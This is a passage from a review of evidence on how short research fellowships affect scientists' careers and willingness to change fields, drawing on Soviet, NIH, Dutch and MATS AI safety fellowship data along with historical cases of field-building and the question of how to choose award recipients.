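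Ganguli's 2011 working paper compares 543 scientists whose first qualifying paper came out in 1988 with 386 whose paper came out in 1987. It fits trend lines on each side of the cutoff using scientists with dates from 1983 to 1991. The two groups had similar ages, fields and earlier records, although more of the eligible group lived in Russia (71% against 64%). Ganguli repeated the comparison at a cutoff of four papers instead of three, where everyone already qualified, and found no jump in grants or later papers.

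Only 26% of people just above the cutoff received a grant, because they had to apply, and 11% of those just below it appear as recipients, mostly through errors in matching names and dates. Ganguli therefore used the same fuzzy method as the Swiss study.

In the results table, "published at all" is Ganguli's measure of staying in science. The intervals are based on the paper's standard errors and adjusted because those errors come from only nine publication years.

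| Outcome | Just below the line | Effect of the grant | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papers, 1994–97 | 1.7 | +1.9 | +1.1 to +2.7 |
| Papers, 1998–2002 | 1.9 | +2.9 | −0.2 to +6.1 |
| Published at all, 1994–97 | 60% | +8 points | −17 to +33 |
| Published at all, 1998–2002 | 50% | +41 points | +1 to +80 |

By these figures, the grant more than doubled recipients' output, and Ganguli estimates that it cost about $100 per extra paper. It also kept many people in science.

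The 41-point figure needs some care because it scales up a small difference. In the raw data, 55.4% of scientists just above the line published something between 1998 and 2002, compared with 49.5% just below it, a difference of about six points. The share with a grant differed by about 15 points, and six divided by 0.15 is 40. Dividing by 0.15 also multiplies any error in the six points by nearly seven. If the matching missed some real recipients above the line, the divisor is too small and the effect too large.

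Taken literally, the estimate means that about 90% of these recipients were still publishing five to nine years later, in a country whose research system had just collapsed. By Kwiek and Szymula's count, about half of scientists worldwide stop publishing within ten years of their first paper. The true effect is probably well below 41 points, though it could still be large. Ganguli's second method, which follows the same individuals before and after 1993 without scaling anything up, estimates that qualifying for the grant raised output by 20% a year, with an interval from −3% to +49%.

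The grant had no clear effect on staying in science during the first four years, when the money should have mattered most, but a large effect afterwards, which is also strange. Papers take time to appear, so someone who left science in 1993 may have kept publishing for a while. Ganguli also suggests that the grant kept people in touch with research until conditions improved.

These recipients were not early researchers; on average they had published their first paper around 1976, some 17 years before the grant. The closest evidence on younger people comes from the foundation's other programme, which gave $1,000 to the research teams of about 2,000 top scientists. The foundation's surviving records don't name the team members, so Ganguli identified likely ones by looking for the leaders' co-authors whose only paper so far had appeared in 1992 or 1993. The sample had 456 such people, including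 co-authors of similar scientists who didn't win. Those whose leader won were 12 percentage points more likely to publish in the next four years. By 1998–2002 Ganguli found no significant difference. A few hundred dollars may only have delayed their departure, but the group is too small, and its membership too uncertain, to be sure.

### When refused applicants have other money

In the United States, a fellowship of about $120,000 led to about one extra paper. Ganguli's estimates imply that $500 led to nearly five extra papers over nine years in the former Soviet Union. The most natural explanation is substitution, meaning that refused applicants in a well-funded system usually find similar money elsewhere, so the award changes little. When there is no other money, even a small sum may be enough to keep someone in research.

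A simple formula shows how strong this could be. Suppose a share *s* of refused applicants find equivalent funding. Then

effect of the award = (1 − s) × effect of having funding at all.

If funding raises a researcher's chance of staying in research by 40 percentage points, and nobody else offers any, the award raises it by 40 points. If 90% of rejected applicants find equivalent funding elsewhere, the award raises it by only four points. An award in a rich country, where other funding may be easier to find, could therefore have a small effect even if money for research time matters a great deal.

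This argument is an inference from comparing separate studies. No study here varied the supply of other money while holding the award constant, and none measured *s* for NIH fellows. Several findings do point the same way:

- The NIH's budget doubled between 1998 and 2003, and mentors had more grant money with which to hire postdocs. New F32 applications fell from about 2,100 in 1998 to about 1,500 in 2002. Heggeness and colleagues think that people probably took posts on their mentors' grants instead.
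- Ganguli found that the Soviet grants had a larger effect on staying in science outside Moscow, where scientists had fewer other jobs and fewer other funders. For 1998–2002 the estimates are +62 points outside Moscow and −5 points in it.
- Strong refused applicants probably had good alternatives in the Dutch Rubicon competition, where Non and colleagues found no significant effect.

The Moscow comparison is the most useful because it holds the grant, the year and the rules constant. It is also very imprecise, and the interval for the difference between the two estimates includes zero. Ganguli's estimate that the grant cut emigration among Moscow scientists by 32 percentage points is hard to believe, because only about 10% of those just below the cutoff emigrated.

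The Veni results are also evidence against substitution. Narrow winners pulled far ahead of narrow losers in later funding, although the losers were almost as good and the Netherlands funds research generously. If other money were all that mattered, the gap should have been small. An award evidently gives people something that another salary doesn't, such as a line on the CV, the confidence to apply again or the freedom to choose a project. A postdoc on a mentor's grant earns as much as a fellow but works on the mentor's idea.

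*The Impact of Funding through the RF President's Grants for Young Scientists* compared young Russian medical scientists who won grants with rejected applicants. It found no additional rise in winners' papers or citations, or in the number who went on to defend a higher doctorate. If money was still scarce in Russia, unlike in the Netherlands, the substitution argument predicts a gain. Perhaps these applicants had other support by then, since Russian science had moved on from the emergency of 1993. But an explanation like this could reconcile the substitution argument with almost any result, so it needs data on what the rejected applicants lived on. When the study pooled its data with results from the United States, Germany, Norway and Denmark, it found a small effect, which it attributed to the growth of young scientists who were already publishing a lot.

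The Soviet and American studies also covered different kinds of scientists. Ganguli studied established scientists during an economic collapse, and almost anyone with a modest record qualified under the publication rule. The NIH picked its fellows from recent PhDs through competitive review. The two groups might have responded differently even with equal access to other funding.

Heggeness and colleagues call their estimates a lower bound because comparing fellows with refused applicants understates the fellowship's effect if those applicants find other support. This is right for measuring the effect of research training compared with none. A funder deciding whether to offer another fellowship, though, needs to know what it would add to what applicants would have without it.

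Substitution can also move the benefit to somebody else. If a fellowship pays a postdoc whom the mentor would have paid from a grant, the mentor may use the spare salary to hire a second researcher. The laboratory then gains a researcher, though the fellow's career is unchanged. A study that compares fellows with refused applicants would miss this gain, and a funder might wrongly conclude that it had wasted its money. In a new field with few established grant-holders, neither effect is likely to be large, because few mentors have money to hire anybody.

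The United States may soon provide a harsher test of how funding affects careers, because in 2025 the federal government cancelled or cut back many research and training grants, and some early researchers lost support they already had. An evaluator could compare them with people in similar fields who kept their awards. The comparison would be difficult because officials often chose which grants to cancel by subject, and because the same cuts reduced the mentors' grants that would normally have supported people who lost a fellowship. Publication records will also take time to show who left research.

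## Drawing researchers to a new topic

A funder who wants more research in general can count it as a success when recipients publish more or stay in research, but a funder building a field also needs them to work on its subject. Suppose a programme supports 100 people, and five years later 90 are still in research but only 15 work on the new topic. The programme has done very well on the usual measures, but the field has gained at most 15 people, some of whom might have joined without the programme.

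Most studies of short awards could not detect a failure to draw researchers to a new topic, because they count papers, co-authors, grants or posts. The Swiss mobility study did check subjects, and found that award winners stayed in their old field. One reason few studies check is that most schemes let recipients choose their own topic, so evaluators have no target to compare against. Counting papers is also much easier than working out what they are about.

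Some economists have got around this problem by using software to measure how much a scientist's new work differs from their earlier work. They have mostly studied established scientists, and their results suggest that it is hard to get scientists to change topics by offering them grants.

### The price of a new direction

Scientists can ask the NIH to fund a project on almost any health subject. The agency also issues calls for proposals on subjects it chooses, and reserves money for the winners. Myers (2020), in *The Elasticity of Science*, used these calls to estimate how much money it takes to get a scientist to propose work on a different subject.

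Myers first needed to know how far each call lay from each scientist's earlier work. The measure comes from an algorithm at the US National Library of Medicine, which scores the similarity of two texts *a* and *b* as

similarity(a, b) = Σ w(j, a) × w(j, b), with w(j, x) = λ(j, x) / √f(j).

w(j, x) is the weight of topic j in text x. It grows with how often the topic comes up in the text (through λ) and shrinks if the topic is common everywhere (through f). Two abstracts that both keep mentioning rhesus monkeys therefore score higher than two that both keep mentioning patients.

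Myers then modelled the decision to apply, assuming that scientists do so if the expected payoff exceeds the burden of applying. The payoff depends on the money on offer, the likely number of rivals and how well the call fits the scientist's past work. The burden also depends on the fit. Myers could use data on who applied to which calls to calculate how much extra money makes up for a worse fit.

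Myers estimates that shifting a scientist's research topic by one standard deviation, which the working paper's abstract calls "a qualitatively small difference", takes four times the funds, or an extra $1 million a year. The abstract is reprinted in the Marginal Revolution blog post *The elasticity of science* (2018).

An example in the online appendix shows how small the difference is. For a scientist whose latest paper tested a Zika vaccine in rhesus monkeys, an unusually close next project would be a trial of a dengue vaccine in the same species. An average next project would be a vaccine against the monkey relative of HIV, again in rhesus monkeys. Myers estimates that the scientist would want a fourfold rise in expected funding to work on the HIV relative instead of dengue. Most people outside virology would hardly call that a change of topic, and a field builder usually wants a much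 bigger one.

Expected funding is the size of a grant multiplied by the chance of winning it, so a funder can raise it by improving the odds, without paying more per grant. Improving them from one in five to four in five would quadruple expected funding, but the funder would have to accept weaker proposals. Scientists seem to care about the odds. According to the ACSH, an American science-advocacy group that summarised the working paper, they valued having one fewer rival at about $80,000 in award money.

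The extra $1 million both attracts researchers and pays for research that the funder may value. Myers concludes in the published abstract that more productive scientists pursue the targeted grants, which may more than offset the grants' higher cost.

Whether scientists applied depended far more on how close a call was to their past work than on the money offered. Being in the top 1% of scientists by similarity to a call had roughly 100 times the effect of being at the 80th percentile, according to the American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020). A call for work on a new topic will mostly attract the few people whose work is already close to it. If there are none, even a call offering a lot of money may draw few applicants.

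The money also does not seem to keep researchers on a new topic for long. According to the ACSH summary, winning one of these grants raised a scientist's publications by 16 to 24%, but many winners returned to their earlier interests when the grant ended. That summary is muddled in places, so the finding deserves less weight than the estimates from Myers's own pages.

The estimate could be too high or too low, because the NIH doesn't choose its subjects at random. Staff told Myers that they use calls to fill gaps where the agency has no active grants, and scientists may have been avoiding those areas for good reasons. Congress also pushes for research on particular diseases, sometimes ones where the science looks promising. The bias from filling gaps matters less than usual to a field builder, since a new field is also a gap that most scientists have avoided.

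The estimate is of limited use here because it describes people who already run laboratories. Myers attributes the high price to their equipment, single pieces of which routinely cost more than $100,000, and to the knowledge and preferences that come with years in one specialty. A new PhD owns no equipment and has spent far fewer years in a specialty. At the NIH's current rate, $1 million would also pay the stipends of about 15 first-year postdocs.

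### Losing impact by moving far

Hill, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *The Pivot Penalty in Research*, studied what happens to scientists who move to a new topic. Their data cover 37 million papers from 1970 to 2020 and 1.8 million American patents, by people with at least five papers or five patents.

They measured a move by the journals a person cites. For each paper, they compared its references with those in the author's papers from the previous three years:

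pivot size = 1 − cosine similarity of the two lists of journals.

The cosine is 1 if the lists have the same mix of journals and 0 if they have none in common. If half of an author's earlier references went to journal A and half to journal B, and a new paper splits its references equally between A and C, the cosine and the pivot are both 0.5. The researchers give the examples of three scientists who wrote COVID-19 papers, whose pivots were 0.18, 0.51 and 0.95.

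A paper counts as high-impact if it is among the 5% most cited from its year and field, so the average paper has a 5% chance. Hill and colleagues found that the chance drops as the pivot gets larger, which they call the pivot penalty. They found it in patents as well as papers. The penalty remained when they measured the pivot against the author's whole career instead of three years of it, and when they measured it using 154 broad fields instead of 40,225 journals.

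Researchers may change topics because their work is going badly, in which case the move isn't what lowers their impact. But the pandemic gave scientists in many fields a reason to change topics that had nothing to do with how their careers were going, and Hill and colleagues found the penalty in COVID-19 research too. Scientists still chose whether to work on COVID-19, so selection may explain some of the penalty.

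The researchers attribute the penalty to the fact that a scientist's expertise, reputation and contacts belong to the old community and don't carry over well to a new one. An anonymous reviewer, in The Unjournal's *Evaluation 1 of "Adaptability and the Pivot Penalty in Science and Technology"* (2025), praised the data behind an earlier draft but thought it under-explored the benefits of pivoting. The reviewer also suggested that the timing of rewards or changes in what journal editors want might explain part of the pattern. For example, some of the penalty would be only a delay if work in an unfamiliar area takes longer to gain recognition.

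Another explanation applies only to new fields. Hill and colleagues compare a paper's citations with those of everything in its broad field, but a paper on a topic that 50 people study can't collect many citations from within the topic. Someone who moves into a young subject may therefore look less influential just because few people work on it. This part of the penalty should shrink as the field grows, but the first researchers to arrive still face it, and hiring committees that count citations will judge them less favorably for it.

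The data leave out most doctoral students because they have fewer than five papers. These students have little expertise or reputation and few contacts, so according to the researchers' explanation, they should have less to lose from changing topic.

### Changing subject before the PhD

Xiang, David and colleagues (2026) partially test this idea in *The Costs of Early-career Disciplinary Pivots*. They analysed all 171,347 PhD applications to one large public research university in the United States between 2013 and 2023. In 38.5% of them, the applicant wanted to study a different subject from their last degree. The researchers used the text of published abstracts to score how far apart the two subjects were.

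Pivoters had slightly weaker credentials, with undergraduate grades about 0.08 points lower on a four-point scale. Xiang and colleagues compared people with similar grades, test scores and backgrounds who applied to the same programme in the same year, and found that the average pivot cut the chance of admission by 0.8 percentage points (interval 0.2 to 1.4), from a base of 15%. That is a small effect, about the same as a 0.06-point drop in undergraduate grades.

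The disadvantage was larger after admission. At any given time, the average pivoter who was still enrolled was about 11% less likely to graduate than a similar non-pivoter (interval 1 to 19%). For example, if 30% of the remaining non-pivoters finish in a particular year, about 27% of the remaining pivoters do. Pivoters published about as much as non-pivoters and were cited about as often. They were no more likely to be among the top fifth of their cohort, so there was no sign that changing subject is a risky choice that occasionally leads to great success.

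Xiang and colleagues emphasise that there is a penalty even this early, before anyone has a reputation to lose. For a funder, its small size matters more. The students took longer but did not lose impact, whereas the established scientists in Hill and colleagues' data lost impact. The two studies measure distance differently, and this one covers a single university, so they can't show exactly how much smaller the penalty is for an early move. Some pivoters whom the committee admitted may also have had strengths that the data don't record, which would hide part of the penalty.

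A letter of recommendation from someone in the new subject seems to help. The average pivot lowered a student's chance of admission by about 1.1 percentage points without such a letter and by about 0.3 with one. The difference is not significant on the researchers' main measure of distance, but it is on both of their alternative measures. Selection must explain part of it, since students who have found a referee in the new subject are probably keener and better prepared than those who haven't. But a summer school or a few weeks in a laboratory is one of the few ways a student can meet such a referee, and this may be one of the most useful things a brief award can offer someone changing subject.

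### Doctors who avoided the draft at the NIH

The best evidence that a short award can change the rest of people's careers comes from the NIH's Associate Training Programs during the Vietnam War. From 1953, the programmes brought recent medical graduates to the NIH campus in Bethesda, Maryland, for two or three years of supervised research. Associates became officers of the US Public Health Service, which counted as military service, so the programmes became much more attractive when the government began drafting doctors for an unpopular war. About a fifth of eligible graduates applied in 1963 and, according to anecdotal accounts, close to 80% did by 1971. After the draft ended, the NIH couldn't fill its places.

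Most applicants for research fellowships already want to do research, but many of the doctors who applied to this NIH programme mainly wanted to stay out of Vietnam. *Long-term Effects from Early Exposure to Research* (Azoulay, Greenblatt and Heggeness, 2020) followed 3,075 men who reached the interview stage between 1965 and 1975. Of these, 1,929 attended the programme. The other 1,146 can serve as a comparison group only because an archivist found their application cards in 2015, when the cards were thought to have been destroyed by the NIH.

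The interviewers had little information about applicants, since the typical one had published nothing. Harold Varmus, who later won a Nobel Prize, thought his literature degree had got him in, because the head of the laboratory was married to a poet who had complained that her husband's colleagues seldom talked about books. Selection was still far from random, because applicants with two or more student papers were about 20% more likely to get a place than those with none, and graduates of leading medical schools also had better chances.

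Azoulay and colleagues corrected for this by *inverse probability weighting*. They estimated each man's chance of attending from his record at the time, then gave more weight to those who attended when they were unlikely to, or didn't when they were likely to. If applicants with a certain record had an 80% chance of attending, each one who attended counts 1.25 times (1 divided by 0.8), and each one who didn't counts five times (1 divided by 0.2). After weighting, attendees and non-attendees have the same mix of records. For outcomes such as publications, a further weight adjusts for people who left research.

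| Outcome | Attended | Did not attend | Effect after weighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| First job after training in academia | 76% | 57% | +11 points |
| First job focused on research | 69% | 46% | +17 points |
| Papers after training | 77.8 | 37.3 | +68% |
| Joined the scientific elite | 7.7% | 2.2% | 1.8 times the odds |

The elite here are winners of a Nobel Prize or one of a few top American honours and grants. The weighting shrinks most of the gaps in research output by between a quarter and a half, but they remain very large. The abstract describes attendees as twice as likely to choose a research job, but this is true only of the odds. The probability was 17 percentage points above a base of 46%, an increase of about a third.

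The weights can only correct for what the application cards and other records contain. Attendees had applied to an average of 3.9 NIH institutes, compared with 2.9 for non-attendees, which suggests that they were more eager. The researchers had hoped to use the draft lottery as a natural experiment, but a man's lottery number did not predict whether he attended. Selection may therefore explain some of the remaining effect.

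However, many refused applicants trained in research elsewhere, only one seems to have served in the Vietnam theatre, and attendees spent just six months longer in training overall. This compares the NIH with whatever else an ambitious young doctor could find, so by the substitution argument the effect ought to be small. The large effect suggests that the NIH gave people something they couldn't get elsewhere.

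Azoulay and colleagues argue that part of what attendees gained was a way of working. They sorted the men's papers by their National Library of Medicine index terms and counted a paper as *translational* if it dealt with a disease and also used laboratory methods. Among men who published after training, the translational share of attendees' papers was about 30% higher than in the comparison group. Basic science made up 19.9% of attendees' papers, against 10.4%. These are raw differences, and men who liked laboratory work were probably more likely to get in. The researchers nonetheless conclude that the training had a lasting effect on the direction of people's research, and that the style spread through American medicine as former associates rose to senior posts.

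In a 2019 version of the paper, Azoulay and colleagues describe how James Shannon, an early head of the NIH, encouraged basic and clinical researchers to work together. The building had laboratories next to wards on the same floor, and associates could take evening courses in basic science. Former associates also remembered the quality of the other young doctors the draft had sent there. A funder can copy the courses and the layout, but no peacetime fellowship will attract most of a profession's graduates.

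The effect on topic was probably easier to achieve because these men had done little research and were choosing a style for the first time. However, the share of attendees in research-focused jobs fell from 69% at the start of their independent careers to 52% at the end.

### Fields that took hold and fields that didn't

The NIH physicians entered a large and well-funded profession. People building a new field can't be sure that a profession will form at all, and the evidence on whether it will is mostly historical. *Some Case Studies in Early Field Growth* (Muehlhauser 2017), written for Open Philanthropy, a foundation that wanted to build up research on the risks of advanced AI, concluded that funders have already tried most of the obvious methods, such as workshops, fellowships, courses, professorships and centres, and that these often work.

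This evidence is weaker than it sounds. Muehlhauser picked cases partly for their good sources, and historians seldom write about a field that never got going. The cases also have no comparison groups. They are more useful for showing what funders paid for besides the awards.

Bioethics is the case Muehlhauser studied most closely. From the 1960s, new treatments such as heart transplants, and later the scandal over the Tuskegee syphilis study, raised ethical questions. American doctors mostly preferred to avoid them, and theologians and philosophers took them up. From 1969 the Rockefeller Foundation and other donors funded the Hastings Center, which ran workshops and a visiting scholars programme, but also hired full-time researchers and started what became the field's leading journal. In 1971 the Kennedy Foundation funded a second institute at Georgetown University, which within three years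 had 20 full-time scholars and 55 graduate students. The institute also built a research library, and its early staff wrote two of the field's most influential texts. The Kennedy Foundation also helped to start teaching programmes at Harvard and the University of Wisconsin.

Muehlhauser puts the total at $10 million to $20 million from the late 1960s through the 1970s. The results were large for that amount of money. In a 1972 survey, none of the 94 American medical schools that replied required a course in medical ethics. By 1984, 84% did. Doctors had written few teaching materials, so the schools used the bioethicists' books.

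Historians disagree about how much credit the funders deserve. Renée Fox and Judith Swazey think bioethics would very likely have failed at the start without private and federal money. Robert Baker puts more weight on the American Medical Association, which had declined for decades to make authoritative statements on ethics, leaving a gap for others. In Europe, where doctors faced the same new technologies but had kept their authority over medical ethics, bioethicists remained secondary figures. Muehlhauser guesses that the field would have grown much more slowly without its early donors, who also got lucky. None of these accounts separates the effect of the visiting scholarships from that of the institutes, which would be hard to do.

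Law and economics, which uses economic reasoning to analyse legal rules, relied more on short awards. Muehlhauser's account draws on Steven Teles's 2008 history, *The Rise of the Conservative Legal Movement*. The subject began at the University of Chicago in the 1940s and 1950s, and its later growth owed much to the organiser Henry Manne. He raised money for seminars of several weeks that taught economics to law professors, for similar courses for federal judges, and for the Olin fellowships, which paid for economics students to take a law degree. Of 33 Olin fellows, 16 went on to academic posts, mostly in law schools.

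Almost half is an impressive share for people changing discipline, though nobody knows how many would have become law professors anyway. The fellows also had a growing number of law-school centres to go to. Manne had set up the first one for the subject, and from the early 1980s the John M. Olin Foundation paid for programmes and centres at elite law schools. After Chicago, Yale and Harvard had them, other schools wanted to keep up, and eight more set up their own between 1986 and 1989. The Olin Foundation and its allies spent at least $4.45 million on the subject from 1985 to 1989, and Olin kept funding it for more than a decade afterwards.

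Law and economics also had advantages that a grant can't supply. Douglas Baird, later dean of Chicago's law school, remembered that good work was easy because nobody had yet applied basic economics to most areas of law. He recalled articles that went from idea to acceptance by a major law review in four days. A newcomer to a subject like this faces hardly any pivot penalty. Conservative donors also liked the conclusions the field tended to reach, which gave it patient funders that another young subject might not find.

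Molecular nanotechnology, the idea of tiny machines that build things atom by atom, has had a small group of committed advocates since the mid-1980s. Cryonics, which freezes people in the hope that future medicine can revive them, is older. Philanthropists kept both going for decades, but neither became a normal academic field. The US government's National Nanotechnology Initiative largely left out Eric Drexler, the founder of molecular nanotechnology. Most of what people now call nanotechnology is chemistry and materials science.

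The simplest explanation is that scientists doubted the central claims, and Muehlhauser accepts that this may be the whole explanation. But he also noticed that both groups went to the popular press before they had done much technical work, and that both disparaged established scientists in neighbouring fields. Those scientists responded by excluding them. By one cryonics advocate's account, which may be biased, societies of cryobiologists blocked cryonicists from joining and passed over members with links to them. A young scientist with a fellowship in such a field would have had trouble finding a supervisor, a journal or a job among the people best placed to offer one.

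### First awards and later posts

Funders who want researchers to change topic will usually have more success with early-career applicants. Established scientists want a lot of extra money to change topic even slightly, and many seem to return to their old work when the funding ends. Students lose a modest amount of time by switching. Doctors with almost no research experience took up a new kind of work and often continued it for decades.

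The funder can make changing subject even easier. If people who switch take longer to finish, a fellowship that covers a few extra months makes up for much of that disadvantage. A brief placement can introduce them to a senior researcher in the new field who will later write them a reference. It also makes sense to recruit from neighbouring subjects first, because closeness to the topic strongly predicted who answered the NIH's calls. Talks at computer science conferences also mainly led people to cite work close to their own. Someone from a more distant subject may need a year of training before they can realistically take on a project in the new one.

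Early researchers have to find another job soon, and that job will decide what they work on next. Suppose a field has 100 posts and people hold them for ten years on average, so about ten fall vacant each year. If funders train 50 fellows a year, no more than one in five can get a post in the field, however good the fellowship is. Placing half of them would require 15 new posts a year on top of the ten vacancies. The supply of posts also limits how many fellows can stay in AI safety.

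Some of the fellows without posts will continue working on the topic in other departments, as many law-and-economics scholars did in ordinary law schools, if neighbouring fields are willing to hire them. This is another reason to stay on good terms with those fields. The rest will work on whatever their next employer pays for. A funder with a fixed budget may therefore build the field faster by awarding 25 fellowships a year instead of 50 and spending the money saved on second awards for fellows who stay on the topic, or on lectureships and centres that can employ them.

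## Choosing who gets the award

A funder that makes fewer awards has to choose more carefully who gets them. Most panels look for the applicants most likely to succeed. A funder trying to add researchers to a field should care more about those whose careers the award would change most, and these may be different people.

Suppose four people apply for two fellowships, and the funder somehow knows each person's chance of working in the field five years later.

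| Applicant | Chance without the award | Chance with it | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, who has published in the field and has another offer | 90% | 95% | 5 |
| B, a strong student from a neighbouring subject | 55% | 80% | 25 |
| C, a capable student with no contacts in the field | 30% | 60% | 30 |
| D, who has little aptitude for research | 10% | 15% | 5 |

A panel that picks the applicants most likely to succeed chooses A and B. On average 1.75 of them end up in the field, but the awards account for only 0.30 of that. Picking B and C puts 1.40 people in the field, and the awards account for 0.55. The second choice adds nearly twice as many researchers but gives the programme a lower placement rate, so a funder that advertises that rate has a reason to prefer A to C. Picking the weakest applicants doesn't maximise the gain either, because D gains as little from an award as A does.

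Selection panels don't know what an applicant's chances would be without the award. They can ask applicants what they would do if refused, but applicants have a reason to make their alternatives sound poor.

### Who gained most in earlier studies

The earlier studies give some clues about where different groups belong in this table. People with few alternatives often gained most, such as Soviet scientists outside Moscow, people without a tenured post among the EU's career grant winners, and first-time movers in the Swiss scheme. Other results point to larger gains for people who were already doing well. Presenting at economics conferences was associated with publication in better journals mainly for prominent authors, and the Polish grant's only gain in foreign co-authorship was among winners who were young or already productive.

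Both could be true if an award helps most when someone has the skill to use it and no other way to get what it provides, like B and C. But the pattern is too inconsistent to use as a selection rule. The studies measured different outcomes, and the intervals for the Swiss and Soviet differences between groups include zero.

### How well panels predict success

Grant panels are only modestly good at predicting success. *Funding the runners-up beats a golden ticket* (Wang, 2026) reviews the evidence, including a study of how well panels' rankings separated grants that led to a top-tenth paper from grants that did not. Across 6,873 American heart and lung grants, the rankings had an AUC of 0.52, meaning a randomly picked success had a 52% chance of ranking above a randomly picked failure, compared with 50% for random rankings.

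Panels also disagree with one another. In an Australian study that Wang cites, 59% of 620 funded grants would sometimes have been turned down if different reviewers had scored them.

Most of this evidence covers funded projects, and it mainly concerns established scientists. For early researchers, *Getting funded in a highly fluctuating environment* cites van den Besselaar and Sandström's finding that grant winners performed no better than the best unsuccessful applicants. The panel may still have been right about the other applicants it rejected.

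### What MATS knows about its applicants

The most detailed evidence on choosing people for a new field comes from MATS (2026), an analysis of admissions to a research fellowship in AI safety, the field that tries to prevent harm from advanced AI. Fellows spend 10 to 12 weeks on a project with a mentor. The website hosting the analysis names no author, but MATS staff or someone working for them almost certainly wrote it, because it uses MATS's application records and mentors' ratings and gives advice on the next intake. MATS does not seem to have published a version under its own name, so the analysis is best treated as an internal working paper.

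About 2,200 people applied for the summer 2026 cohort. A language model screened out the clearly unsuitable ones and graded the rest. About 600 went on to the last stage, where mentors ranked the people they wanted, and MATS made about 120 offers. For applicants to the largely experimental "empirical" track, the grade was

score = 0.50 × research skills + 0.35 × technical skills + 0.15 × soft skills.

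MATS multiplied the research part of each applicant's score by 1 for directly relevant experience, 0.85 for experience in an adjacent area and 0.60 for experience in a distant one. This is sensible if the aim is to find people who can start work at once, but it works against people from other subjects, who may be less likely to enter the field without help.

Mentors have not yet rated the 2026 cohort, but they rated the previous three. MATS's *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* measures how much of the variation in those ratings the application data can explain. MATS's *Does the CodeSignal paradox replicate across cohorts?* does the same for a commercial coding test.

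| Cohort | Fellows in the regression | Variation in ratings explained | Same, adjusted for chance | Coding test: AUC for admission | Coding test: correlation with ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 57 | 8% | 0% | 0.71 | −0.11 |
| 8 | 67 | 34% | 23% | 0.70 | −0.18 |
| 9 | 55 | 26% | 12% | 0.78 | +0.02 |

The adjusted column is a standard correction, calculated here by counting five application measures in cohort 7 and nine in the others. The correction is needed because even nine random numbers per person would explain some of the variation among 55 people. The website's text gives the explained share as below 25%, but two of its three figures are higher.

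The ratings are also a poor measure of the fellows. MATS matches about 120 fellows with about 100 mentors, so most mentors rate only one or two people, and nobody can tell whether a high rating reflects an excellent fellow or a generous mentor. Mentors scored four separate qualities, but the scores mostly rose and fell together, which suggests they were recording one general impression.

The analysis concludes that MATS should drop the coding test or give it less weight, because it predicted who got in but not who did well. The data don't fully support that conclusion, because only admitted people have ratings, and a test that helps choose among applicants can look useless among those admitted. A commenter on a post by Yale EA, a student group with a similar problem, gave the example of professional basketball, where height has little to do with pay because all the players are tall.

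If test scores correlate at 0.4 with performance among all applicants, and the scores of those admitted are half as spread out, the correlation among fellows falls to about 0.2. It can even turn negative, because applicants with poor coding scores usually get in only if they are impressive in some other way. The small negative correlations in two cohorts are therefore compatible with a useful test, but they suggest that small differences in coding scores among strong candidates should count for little.

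To settle this, MATS would have to follow people it turned down. Bornmann, Wallon and Ledin (2008) did this for a short award, the EMBO postdoctoral fellowship. In *Does the Committee Peer Review Select the Best Applicants for Funding?*, they collected later publications for the 130 winners and 538 rejected applicants.

In the MATS data, reviewers' scores for applicants' publication records were the most consistent predictor of both better ratings and later papers. MATS's *Do application features predict post-program publications?* found that application data as a whole predicted who would publish with an AUC of 0.72 to 0.78, but its samples were as small as 21 people and it tested the predictions on the same people used to fit them. A publication record is also a sign that someone may not need the fellowship. It helps a panel find people like A, but gives much less information about B and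 C.

Better selection may not make much difference. According to MATS's *Cross-cohort validation & discovery (7.0–10.0)*, average ratings stayed between 7.2 and 7.5 out of ten over four cohorts, even though MATS partly centralised its reviewing. The analysis takes this to mean that the quality of the applicant pool matters more than the selection method. The ratings may also have stayed steady because mentors adjust their standards to the fellows they get.

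### Sixty first impressions

The other evidence from AI safety is much rougher. LawrenceC's *Evaluations (of new AI Safety researchers) can be noisy* (2023) includes ratings from an anonymous senior researcher. This person listed 60 junior people they had met before 2021 who already wanted to work on AI safety, guessed how promising each had seemed at the time, and rated how promising each seemed now.

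The average rating rose by only 0.05 on a ten-point scale, but the standard deviation of the changes was 1.37, which is large given that most scores fell between 5 and 8. The two people who now looked best had originally seemed "somewhat above average" and "below average".

One person gave both sets of scores, and gave the early ones from memory after learning how things had turned out. Hindsight usually makes early judgements look better than they were, so the real first impressions may have been even less accurate. A single meeting also gives less information than a full application with a work test.

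### Should funders care mostly about exceptional people?

Some people who run AI safety fellowships say the marginal recipient is the wrong person to study. They expect two or three fellows in a cohort to achieve more than all the others combined, and they run the programme mainly for those few. If they are right, a regression discontinuity at the funding line measures the effect on the fellows who matter least to the programme's results. Others usually reply that exceptional people are also the most likely to succeed without the fellowship.

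Each side is looking at one half of the same product:

value added = (chance of success with the award − chance without it) × value of the person's work.

Suppose an exceptional applicant's work would be worth 100 units and a marginal recipient's work 10. If the award raises the marginal recipient's chance of doing that work from 30% to 60%, it adds three units. If it raises the exceptional applicant's chance from 90% to 95%, it adds five units, so the exceptional applicant is the better choice. But if it raises that chance only from 90% to 92%, it adds two units, and the marginal recipient is the better choice. The decision can therefore depend on a difference of three percentage points, and a lottery would need about 3,200 people in each group to detect a rise from 90% to 92%. Helping an outstanding researcher start a year sooner could also be valuable, even if they were certain to start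 eventually.

Young doctors who trained in the Vietnam-era NIH programme were more likely to join the scientific elite later, even after the researchers adjusted for selection. This is the best sign that training can produce more exceptional careers, and it counts against the idea that people like them would always succeed without it. But the doctors trained for two or three years, so a three-month fellowship would probably do less.

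It also matters whether a panel can recognise exceptional people in advance. The 60 ratings suggest that one experienced researcher couldn't do so from a single meeting. Yale EA found no correlation between interview scores and how involved its fellows later became, and some people it had barely accepted became extremely involved. Its groups were tiny, with intervals as wide as −0.67 to +0.66, so the scores may still have been useful. But if exceptional people are scattered through the rankings, some of them are near or below the funding line, and the marginal place is worth more than the organisers assume.

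An inexpensive next step would be to list the leading researchers in a field and find out how many had applied for its fellowships and whether they got them. If many succeeded despite being turned down, that would support the sceptics. The list would miss anyone who gave up after a rejection, so it would make fellowships look less important than they are.

### Partial lotteries

If reviewers can't reliably tell the applicants near the line apart, a funder can draw lots among them. Fang and Casadevall (2016), in *Research Funding*, argued for this on the grounds that panels can't pick out the best proposals accurately. The most common procedure has three steps:

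1. Reviewers decide whether each application is good enough to fund.
2. The funder rejects those that are not.
3. The funder draws winners at random from the rest until the money runs out.

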